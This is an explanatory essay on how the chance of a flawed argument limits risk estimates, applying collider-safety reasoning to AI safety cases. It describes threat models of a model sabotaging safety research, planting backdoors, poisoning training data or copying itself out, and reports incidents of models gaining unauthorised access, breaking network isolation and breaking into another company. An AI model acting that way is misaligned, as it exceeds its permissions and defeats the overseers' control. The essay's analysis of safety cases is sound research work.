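# The probability of a flawed argument in AI safety cases

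## How the chance of an error limits a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear industry, carmakers and healthcare providers use safety cases, and in the last few years the companies that develop frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) have promised to write them too. Any safety case may contain an error serious enough to invalidate its conclusion, and the probability of such an error limits how low a risk the case can support. If someone argues that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, but one in a thousand arguments of that quality is wrong, the possibility of an error may well matter far more than the one-in-a-billion risk.

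The best-known version of this point comes from *Probing the Improbable* (2008, in print 2010), by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper dealt with physics experiments that, according to some speculative theories, might destroy the Earth.

### Safety cases, inability and alignment

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal safety case to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Writers on AI tend to borrow the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which limits the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for a chatbot that answers customers' questions therefore does not apply to the same model working unsupervised on a bank's servers. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Google DeepMind had by 2025 committed to safety cases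 for future models that cross set capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents.

An inability argument is that a model is safe, even without safeguards, because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example that if a model is too weak at hacking for a skilled person to cause harm with it, it probably cannot cause harm by hacking on its own either. An alignment argument is that a model is safe because it would not pursue the harm, even if it could. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, introduced much of this vocabulary. It calls alignment arguments "trustworthiness" arguments and places between the two a "control" argument, that outside measures would stop the model from causing a catastrophe. Developers were likely to begin with inability arguments,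 and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) forecast that they would have to move on from them as models crossed successive dangerous thresholds.

Someone judging either kind of case faces the same problem as someone reading a physicist's safety report. The conclusion holds if the argument is sound, but the reader can't tell from the document alone whether it is.

### The formula and its lower bound

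X stands for the catastrophe happening and A for the argument being sound. The sign ¬ means "not", so ¬A stands for the argument being flawed. P( ) means "the probability of" and a vertical bar means "given that", so P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound.

This is the only probability that the writers of a report can supply. They may be frank about their doubts, and they can allow for the failure of one part of the argument by adding a second part that would do the same job. They cannot allow for every way in which the whole might be wrong, because that would take a further argument standing above it, and the further argument could be wrong too. A decision-maker wants P(X), the probability of the catastrophe with no "given that" attached. The two are related by a basic rule of probability:

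P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

The rule splits the possibilities into two cases, because the argument is either sound or flawed. The first product is the chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway. The second, called the error term, is the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. Together they cover every way the catastrophe can happen.

Ord and colleagues work through an example in which a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, but a careful reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that it is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe. If there were a billion separate projects, each with a report of this quality, the argument would be sound in 999 million of them, and these would produce about one catastrophe. It would be flawed in the other million,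 and these would produce about a thousand. The total is about 1,001 in a billion, or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the projects with flawed arguments.

The lower bound follows in one step. No probability is less than zero, so the first product in the formula is zero or more, and leaving it out can only make the right-hand side smaller:

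P(X) ≥ P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

The total risk is at least as large as the error term, which is the probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. Suppose this term is one in a million, and the report's own estimate falls from one in a billion to one in a trillion. Across a billion imaginary projects, this virtually eliminates the one catastrophe expected among those with sound arguments, but leaves the thousand expected among those with flawed ones. Even if the report proved the catastrophe impossible, so that P(X|A) was zero, the risk would still be one in a million, because the proof might be flawed.

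The reader has to supply both numbers in the error term. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody is likely to get accurate values for them, but crude values are enough to change the risk estimate. Judging by how often journals retract papers, they think one in a thousand is, if anything, too low for P(¬A). P(X|¬A), the risk if the argument is wrong, is harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. If the reader in the example had put it at one in a million, the error term would have been one in a billion and the report's figure would only have doubled. Two people can accept the mathematics and still differ a thousandfold about the risk because they disagree about P(X|¬A).

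The error term matters little for ordinary risks. If a sound argument puts the chance of some event at 10%, an error term of 0.001% raises it only to 10.001%. The same error term doubles a risk of 0.001%. The stakes also have to be high for the error term to matter. An extra one in a million chance of a house fire is not worth a second analysis, but an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths adds a thousand expected deaths.

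### Theory, model and calculation

Knowing where arguments go wrong helps in assessing P(¬A). Risk analysts commonly separate uncertainty about the model from uncertainty about its parameters, the numbers that go into it. Ord and colleagues find this distinction too crude because it leaves out arithmetic errors and mistakes in the background science. They instead divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations.

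Their example is an asteroid that might hit the Earth. The theory is Newtonian mechanics or general relativity. The model applies the theory to this case by specifying the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies involved, and what to leave out, such as the other planets or the asteroid's inner structure. The calculations use the model to produce a probability of impact. The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning that they can predict the features that matter to the precision required. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for a great many purposes, although physicists know it to be incorrect.

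The argument is sound if the theory is adequate (T), the model is adequate (M) and the calculations are correct (C), which gives

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The middle factor is the chance that the model is adequate given that the theory is. The last factor, the chance that the calculation is correct, is not conditional on the others because someone can do the sums correctly on a bad model or incorrectly on a good one. For example, if each factor were 99.9%, the product would be about 99.7%, and the chance of a flaw would be about three in a thousand.

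In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the rate at which it conducts heat to estimate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Its true age is about 4.5 billion years. The theory available to him was at fault because it left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. A geologist who left out that heat today would be making a modelling error. Ord and colleagues take this as a warning that what counts as a theory error or a modelling error can change over time, and that theory and model can fail together.

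The American nuclear test Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954, was a failure of the model. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers understood the physics, but their model of the explosion left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The case is hard to dismiss because they were able people working in a hard science on something they knew to be dangerous.

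NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error. Control software from Lockheed Martin produced results in Imperial units, but the NASA software that used them expected metric units. Such mistakes are easy to make when different groups do different parts of a calculation, as in most large scientific projects.

Ord and colleagues mention another hazard in the modelling stage. Often several models of a system exist, all known to be incomplete, and a modeller who prefers a particular answer is liable to choose the model that gives it. In a safety assessment, an advocate would like to find that the system is safe, while a protester would like to find that it is dangerous.

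### The evidence from particle colliders

Ord and colleagues used a real example from particle colliders, in which both the numbers and a mistake had been published. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Before it started up, some people feared the collisions might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter made of three kinds of quark instead of the two in ordinary matter. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract ordinary nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. Physicists thought each of these steps was very unlikely.

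Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, wanted a limit on the risk that depended as little as possible on theory. They used the rare head-on collisions between heavy cosmic rays in space, because these, like collisions at RHIC, might leave a strangelet almost at rest. A cosmic ray hitting the Moon would send any strangelet off at nearly the speed of light, and it would probably break up, so the Moon's survival over billions of years is weaker evidence. They estimated how common heavy cosmic rays are, how often two of them collide at matching energies, how many slow strangelets would have built up over ten billion years, and how many of these would have ended up inside newborn stars. A star consumed from within would explode much like a supernova, and a galaxy like ours has only about five supernovae in a thousand years. They concluded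 that astronomers would have noticed the extra explosions if the chance of making a dangerous strangelet were more than 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC was to make about 20 billion collisions a year, which puts the annual risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹.

Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this reasoning. If each step has only a one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴) chance of containing an error of calculation or modelling, a tenth of the rate they think reasonable for a simple sum, the chance of at least one error is about 30 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.3%. That is more than a million times the risk the paper was meant to establish. The 0.3% is the chance that the argument is flawed, not the chance of losing the planet. Multiplying it by P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster given a flaw, gives the error term in the risk estimate. For that term to stay under two in a billion, P(X|¬A) would have to be below about seven in ten million.

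In the laboratory's safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues agreed that the supernova limit could fail. If strangelets decayed after about a ten-millionth of a second, they could do harm in a laboratory but would never reach a star, and the limit "evaporates". They added that a flaw in the limit doesn't make dangerous strangelets more likely, and that four separate improbable things would have to be true for any danger to exist. They therefore considered P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, to be tiny because of other physics. This reply is fair as far as it goes, but it again relies on theory, which Dar and colleagues had tried to avoid.

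Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, reports that the first version of the Brookhaven review presented the limits from nature as sufficient reassurance by themselves, and that the reviewers withdrew this claim after he objected. As he understands it, the US government had by then allowed the experiments to go ahead, partly based on the first version. Kent also pointed out that neither group had said how confident it was in the assumptions behind its limits, and he could not see what the limits meant without that information. He stressed that the limits are upper bounds and that the true risk might be zero.

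The published mistake came to light in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that our survival does not show that an experiment is safe, even if nature has run it many times, because nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. If such catastrophes sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the only people left would be in the few lucky regions, and they would see a long and peaceful past. This problem was minor for strangelets, because astronomers can look at other planets and at old stars. It was serious for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and so arrive without warning.

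Tegmark and Bostrom closed the gap with evidence from when the Earth formed. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. From this they derived a rate of at most one natural catastrophe in a billion years. By the Brookhaven figures, accelerators produce the relevant collisions at least a thousand times less often than nature does, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

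Kent soon criticized this repair in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005). He argued that if a planet is at risk only after it forms, its chance of surviving any given time is the same whenever it formed, so the Earth's late formation is no evidence about the risk. He also noted that under the Brookhaven physicists' most cautious assumptions, the factor of a thousand shrinks to ten. In the long version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank him, among others, for finding loopholes in the first version. There they use the formation date only to put an upper limit on the risk of vacuum decay, because a region destroyed early could never have formed planets.

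Ord and colleagues emphasize this episode, and it does support their point about P(¬A), the probability that an argument is flawed, because experts relied on a flawed argument for years and the correction needed attention too. It is weaker evidence about the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, since the corrected limit was lower than the old one and finding the flaw revealed no new danger.

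Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano analysed the question in 2008 and concluded that there was no risk of any significance, but gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano put the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only one in ten thousand, the risk could be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 10⁻³⁶.

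Ord and colleagues asked how small the two unknown numbers would have to be for the LHC's risk to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would tolerate an expected toll of 1,000 deaths from the experiment, the error term, which is the product of the two numbers, must stay below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance that the safety argument is flawed is one in ten thousand, which they consider generous given what happened with RHIC, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15%. They objected that no one had argued that it was this low, though they did not claim that it was higher, and they concluded that the safety report should not be the last word. They also stressed that the numbers were illustrative. The tolerable toll of 1,000 is clearly open to dispute, and Kent guessed that most people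 would accept fewer than about ten certain deaths.

### Two objections

Admitting that an argument may be wrong makes the risk more uncertain, and one might object that uncertainty cuts both ways. Perhaps the flaw, once found, would show the danger to be smaller than the report made out. Ord and colleagues agree that this could happen with an arbitrary estimate. Rearranging the formula shows when it does:

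P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)]

The left-hand side is the correction to the report's figure. It is positive if the catastrophe is more likely when the argument is flawed than when it is sound, and negative if it is less likely. When the report's figure is close to zero, almost any value of P(X|¬A) will be larger, so the correction will raise the estimate. Similarly, it will lower an estimate of 99.9999%.

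The reply is strongest against a claim that a disaster is impossible, because allowing for error cannot lower an estimate of zero. It is weaker against a deliberately pessimistic ceiling, such as the two in a billion for RHIC. The physicists there believed the real risk was far below that ceiling, and someone who shares their confidence in the rest of physics could reject the argument for the ceiling and still put the risk below it. The size of the correction, and occasionally its direction, therefore depends on what else one has reason to believe if the argument fails.

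The other objection is that the situation is hopeless, because every argument has some chance of being flawed, including any new argument offered in support of the old one. Ord and colleagues accept that some doubt will always remain. It can shrink, though, for instance when a second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first leads to the same conclusion. The chance of error does not have to reach zero, but it has to be small compared with the stakes. A remaining chance of one in a million would be small enough for most purposes in engineering, but not for an experiment that put everyone alive at risk.

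Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper, which might contain a mistake. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it does and that a report's risk estimate of one in a billion should be taken at face value. There is still a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The weighted average is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, roughly a hundred times the report's figure.

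## Stating what an AI safety case claims and what could make it wrong

Nobody can estimate the chance that an argument is flawed without seeing the argument. The physicists at Brookhaven published theirs, so Kent and others could criticize each step. AI developers have mostly published test results and a verdict, so anyone who wants to judge their case must first write out how the results support the verdict. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, observed in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* (2025) that the labs were implicitly using low benchmark scores to justify releasing their models.

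### The parts of a case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* divides a safety case into four parts. The scope is the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. The objectives are what must be true for the system to be safe enough, and the arguments connect them to the evidence. The paper sketches a safety case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. Its objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. The scope allows for a year of expected improvement in prompts and in the software that people build around the model. Once improvements use up that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

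An objective like this gives the symbols in the error formula a definite meaning. X is an event that kills at least 1,000 people, and A is the claim that the evidence and reasoning establish the limit of one in ten million. An objective of "no unacceptable risk" does not name an event, so the reader must choose an X before using the formula. Two readers who choose differently may disagree about whether a given mistake invalidates the conclusion.

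A flawed argument can have a true conclusion. If a bug in a grading script marks correct answers as wrong, the low score doesn't show that the model is weak, though it may be.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a safety claim to a forecast that tomorrow will be sunny. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, the claim deserves 95% confidence. A developer can make the strong claim that its system poses no cyber risk, or the weaker claim that the chance of harm above a certain cost is no more than some percentage. The weaker claim is more likely to be right, so it raises P(A), the probability that the argument is sound. But P(X|A), the probability of harm if the argument is sound, is no longer zero.

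How a safety case can fail also depends on the type of argument it makes. Clymer and colleagues distinguish four types, of which only inability, control and alignment arguments are in use. The fourth, deference, relies on a trusted AI adviser's judgement that the model is safe. An inability argument fails if the model is more capable than it appeared in tests. An alignment argument fails if good behaviour in tests does not carry over to the situations that matter. A control argument fails if the model can get around the safeguards, so evaluators assume the model is hostile and have people play its part and try to defeat them. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops such tests, compared this approach in Transformer to the way banks take precautions because a few tellers will be thieves.

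### The cyber inability template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out an inability argument for hacking to make explicit the reasoning developers already relied on when they cited test results. They start from a broad claim and break it into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. Some steps split a claim into parts, and others replace an untestable claim with a similar one that can be tested. Each step is valid only under an assumption, such as that the parts cover the whole claim or that the test resembles the real situation. The paper also lists defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step.

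The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues did not put a number on "unacceptable", because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical threshold reliably and a number would suggest more rigour than the evidence had. Two claims support the top one:

- The model would give no uplift to attackers using conventional methods, in any realistic setting and even without safeguards.
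- The model poses no risk of novel attacks.

Goemans and colleagues rank attackers from novices with no technical skills up to well-resourced states. By their definition, a model gives "uplift" if it enables an attacker to perform as well as one with a higher rank.

The claim about novel attacks is difficult to test because it may be impossible to foresee what they would look like. Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer watch for them after release, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. They point out that harm may occur before the developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Good monitoring might also limit the damage from a novel attack without being evidence for the claim that the model poses no risk of one.

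Barrett and colleagues give a more precise version of this branch, with invented figures. They claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, and infer from past attacks that the damage in that time would not exceed $1 billion. A reader can easily see what would make this false, such as an attack that stays hidden for weeks or a delay between noticing the attack and acting on it.

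The branch about conventional attacks ultimately rests on a test result. Goemans and colleagues divide it into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. They follow one in which a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure such as the energy or water supply. The claim is that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, someone with one to three years of professional experience.

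Evaluators cannot test this on a real power station, so the claims below it are about two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them. In each exercise, the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a prepared system. The bottom claim is that the model, with some help from a human evaluator, scored no higher than the apprentice's baseline on the exercises in finding weaknesses.

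Barrett and colleagues note that this bottom claim follows directly from the evidence, so its probability can be set to one. The doubt lies in the steps above it. The score supports the top claim only if all of these assumptions are true:

1. The evaluators brought out the model's full ability, so the low score was not due to poor prompting, missing tools or the model holding back.
2. They tested the model in the ways a real attacker would use it.
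3. The exercises and the apprentice's score are a good guide to success against real infrastructure.
4. The risk models include the easiest ways to do harm, and a model that cannot help with those cannot help with harder ones.
5. The claim about novel attacks is also true.

For this case, P(¬A) is the probability that at least one of these assumptions is wrong enough to matter. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false but suggest assigning probabilities. Barrett and colleagues have since tried this on a small part of the template.

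The definition of uplift creates a weakness in the fourth assumption. A criminal who uses the model to launch a hundred times as many attacks at the same level of skill has gained no uplift under this definition, so the claim of no uplift could be true while the risk was far from acceptable. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a better framework would cover the scale and frequency of attacks. Barrett and colleagues warn of equivocation, where an argument fails because a key term is ambiguous, and "uplift" is likely to be such a term.

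### Anthropic's case for Claude Mythos Preview

An alignment argument is harder to write down because it does not rest on a single test result. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used heavily for its own work and released to a few customers. The threat is that a model with wide access inside an organisation, acting on its own initiative, exploits, manipulates or tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. For example, it might alter the results of safety research. The assessment leaves out deliberate misuse by people and honest mistakes.

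Anthropic gives priority to versions of this threat that could greatly increase the likelihood of later major harms, for instance by raising the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. So X here is an act that makes a catastrophe more likely, and the risk of the catastrophe itself needs a further estimate. Anthropic considers six ways it might happen:

- The model does deliberately poor work across safety research.
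- It undermines particular pieces of that research.
- It hides backdoors in code for later misaligned models to use.
- It corrupts the training data of future models.
- It copies itself out of the company and operates on its own.
- It keeps running inside the company without authorisation.

For any of these to cause harm, the model has to attempt it and the attempt has to succeed. Anthropic assesses the two separately. In symbols:

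P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Anthropic does not put numbers into this. The first factor calls for an alignment argument, and the second for a control argument about monitoring and security.

Anthropic's evidence that Mythos Preview is unlikely to make an attempt starts with earlier Claude models. Anthropic argues that those models were too poor at keeping secrets to hide dangerous goals throughout heavy use, so they probably had no such goals, since nobody saw warning signs. It treats this as evidence about Mythos Preview because that model came from a broadly similar process. Anthropic gives this argument less weight than it used to, because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases.

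Other evidence comes from training. Anthropic checked the model's training environments, the tasks it practises on, for ones that might reward cheating or seeking power. None scored highly for rewarding power-seeking, but the check for other faults did not catch every problem in time. Monitoring during training found no sign of unexpected, coherent goals, but did find the model gaining extra access to systems when something blocked it.

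Anthropic's researchers also produced misaligned models on purpose, but small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. They used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview, so the result may not carry over. Finally, Anthropic tested the finished Mythos Preview model's alignment and its ability to act covertly.

The second factor depends on systems that review the model's activity, usually after it happens, and on barriers such as sandboxes, which restrict what the model can access.

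Much of this evidence depends on the model not being good enough at deception to fake it, so the case rests partly on an inability argument. Anthropic says it does not believe that the model's deception capabilities "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence". Anthropic uses the tests of covert ability to assess both factors. If those tests underestimated the model, it would be better at hiding a bad intention and evading the monitors than Anthropic had judged, and both parts of the case would be weaker.

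Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also considers Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, so the increase presumably comes from the model's greater capability and the greater autonomy people give it. Anthropic admits errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It does not think they pose significant risks for this model, but says the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

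Anthropic does not give a probability for "very low" in this conclusion. One reader might take it to mean one in a thousand, and another one in a million. A mistake that hid a risk of one in ten thousand would make the conclusion false on the second reading but not the first.

### Theory, model and calculation in AI

Ord and colleagues' division of an argument into theory, model and calculation also applies to AI safety cases. The theory consists of the threat model and the developer's beliefs about how AI models behave. Asteroid predictions rest on Newtonian mechanics, but AI safety cases have no comparably established science to rest on. For example, Anthropic thinks that misalignment left over from early training would be patchy rather than strategic or covert, because it sees no reason to expect otherwise. This may well be right, but a new discovery could overturn it, as the discovery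 of radioactivity overturned Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age.

The threat model in the cyber template has already proved too narrow. Goemans and colleagues wrote about people using a released model to carry out attacks. They left attacks by AI systems acting on their own for later work and considered them speculative. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers cannot rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. A safety case that followed the template perfectly, with every score correct, would not have covered this attack.

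The second kind of error is in the link between the test and real harm, which Ord and colleagues call a "model". Capture-the-flag exercises may leave out whatever makes real attacks hard, or whatever makes them easy. Volunteers who supply the apprentice's baseline may not have an attacker's motives, and evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the AI does badly. Three days after publishing the Mythos Preview assessment, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. Testing one component gives weaker evidence that the full system would catch a real attempt.

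Calculation errors are mistakes in code, grading and statistics. A program might crash and record a failure, a grader might mark a right answer wrong, or the difference between two scores might be noise. Goemans and colleagues recommend independent reviews or a second analysis of the results to catch these mistakes. Small technical faults can also undermine safeguards. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that on 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI got past its network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. It used a misconfiguration in DNS, the service that turns web names into addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

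A reviewer with access to the code and the transcripts has a good chance of finding calculation errors, but an error in the theory may stay hidden until someone thinks of the missing possibility or an incident reveals it. Much of P(¬A) is therefore likely to come from possible errors in the theory, even after a careful review.

### The inability claims that remain

In January 2025 Shlegeris predicted in Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". By late 2026 some had failed and others were still in use, as shown by Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September 2026. The card puts the model past the company's CB-1 threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, but not past CB-2, which concerns novel ones. It also reports no sustained doubling of the pace of AI research and development. Anthropic can therefore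 still make inability arguments about novel weapons and about the acceleration of research, but for known weapons it has to rely on other arguments, such as the strength of its safeguards. The card rates the risk from misalignment as "low", compared with "very low" for Mythos Preview, but neither phrase alone specifies a probability.

OpenAI can no longer make an inability argument about hacking for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The company will not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and it also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not it plans to release that model. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI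 puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named it the company's first model at the Critical cyber level. A cyber safety case for Astra could not start from the claim that the model gives no uplift, so it would have to argue that the safeguards are sufficient or that the model would not carry out attacks on its own initiative.

Errors in the remaining inability claims may also be more dangerous. When a model was far below every threshold, an error in one test probably made little difference, because the model was too weak to do much harm. A model that has crossed the CB-1 threshold is closer to CB-2, so a faulty test for CB-2 is more likely to miss a real ability. In the formula, P(X|¬A) has probably gone up.

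### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

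OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or its release, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026). They recommend that developers avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that would block further progress. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records and attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (IT之家, 2026), several senior leaders should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The leaders responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

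Most of these recommendations are about what a developer should do, but a safety case, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* defines it, has to argue that the system is safe enough and explain why the measures achieve this. A developer could follow every recommendation without stating a claim that might be false. Reviewers with a veto would then have no conclusion to assess, and P(¬A) would have no definite meaning.

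By 18 November OpenAI had gone further, announcing that it had introduced safety cases as a process, required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra while it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A model must pass one safety review before internal use and another before release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

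The type of argument changes between these stages. During research, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. Once the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, together with controls on the system around it. The safety case therefore depends more on the alignment argument just when the model can do more damage, and a flaw in that argument that did little harm in a sandbox could then be serious.

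OpenAI has also given figures that could support a definite claim in a safety case. In August, Help Net Security reported that the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and expected teams to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a likely violation of a critical security boundary was a false alarm. In November, IT之家 reported that OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being instructed to. Together, these figures suggest the claim that OpenAI can stop a misbehaving model within about an hour of noticing a problem. This claim would be false if staff waited for more evidence before pausing the model. Even if it were true, it would not show that the model was safe unless the monitors noticed the problem in time and the model could not do serious harm within the hour.

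## Estimating the chance of error from past research and past safety cases

Once a reader has written out what a safety case claims, the next step is to estimate P(¬A), the probability that the argument is flawed. It is better to start from how often similar work has turned out to be wrong and then adjust for the details of the case, because a flawed argument can look as solid as a sound one. Frontier AI safety cases are too few and too recent to have a track record, so the starting value has to come from related work, such as published science, AI benchmarks and the safety cases of older industries.

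### Retraction rates

Ord and colleagues began with retractions, in which a journal withdraws a paper it has published. They used a 2007 study by Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues of MEDLINE, a database covering more than 5,000 biomedical journals. Journals had retracted 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ of the papers, or about one in 16,000. However, readers scrutinize papers in the top journals much more closely. Using a statistical model, Cokol and colleagues estimated that if every journal received that much scrutiny, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted.

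Even the adjusted rate probably undercounts serious errors. A journal retracts a paper only if the flaw matters, somebody notices it and the journal agrees to act. Biologists miscounted human chromosomes as 48 instead of 46 for more than 30 years, and nobody then had a reason to retract the papers that repeated the mistake.

Journals now retract far more papers than they used to. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, grouped retractions by the paper's publication year, since a retraction typically follows about two years later. They found that journals had retracted about 0.12% of papers from 2021, or one in 830, and that the rate had doubled roughly every 5.6 years since 1992. Price (2025), in *Why Retractions Data Could Be A Powerful Tool For Cleaning Up Science*, quotes a figure from Nature of 0.2% for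 papers from 2022. The raw rate appears to have reached the lower end of Cokol and colleagues' estimated range.

Much of this increase may have nothing to do with honest error. Ord and colleagues wrote that most retractions were due to unintentional mistakes, citing a study by Nath and colleagues. According to *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*, that study covered 395 articles retracted between 1982 and 2002, of which 244 contained unintentional errors and 107 involved misconduct. Later counts found more misconduct than error. Fang and colleagues, cited in *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?*, examined 2,047 retracted biomedical articles in 2012 and attributed 21.3% to error and 67.4% to misconduct. *Retractions in Rheumatology* reports 14.9% for data errors without misconduct and 75.3% for misconduct. If a fifth of the retractions from 2021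 were for honest errors, about one in 4,000 papers was retracted for that reason, well below the one in a thousand that Ord and colleagues treated as a minimum.

Ord and colleagues deliberately left fraud out of their analysis. A reader of an AI safety case can't rule it out, because the developer has a large financial stake in the conclusion. But the fabricated data and fake peer reviews behind many retractions are poor evidence of how often a company's safety team would commit fraud.

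Retraction rates also differ for reasons that probably have little to do with how careful the scientists are. The rate for the United States is about a fifth of the global average. The rate for computer science is about 4.5 times the average, although Venturini and colleagues warn that databases index conference papers inconsistently, which may inflate it. Retraction rates are therefore most useful as a lower bound on the share of papers that are flawed. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of the Retraction Watch database, and Jennifer Byrne, who studies unreliable research, said in The Scientist's *Rising Retraction Rates* that journals would probably need to retract more papers to remove most of the unreliable ones. They still expected flawed research to remain a small proportion of the total.

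People who check work directly find far more mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal in which about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes. They also cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets. Most of these mistakes presumably changed nothing important. Estimates of the error rate in past work therefore range from one in 4,000 to almost nine in ten, depending on what counts as an error and how thoroughly people checked.

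### Errors and failed replications in machine learning

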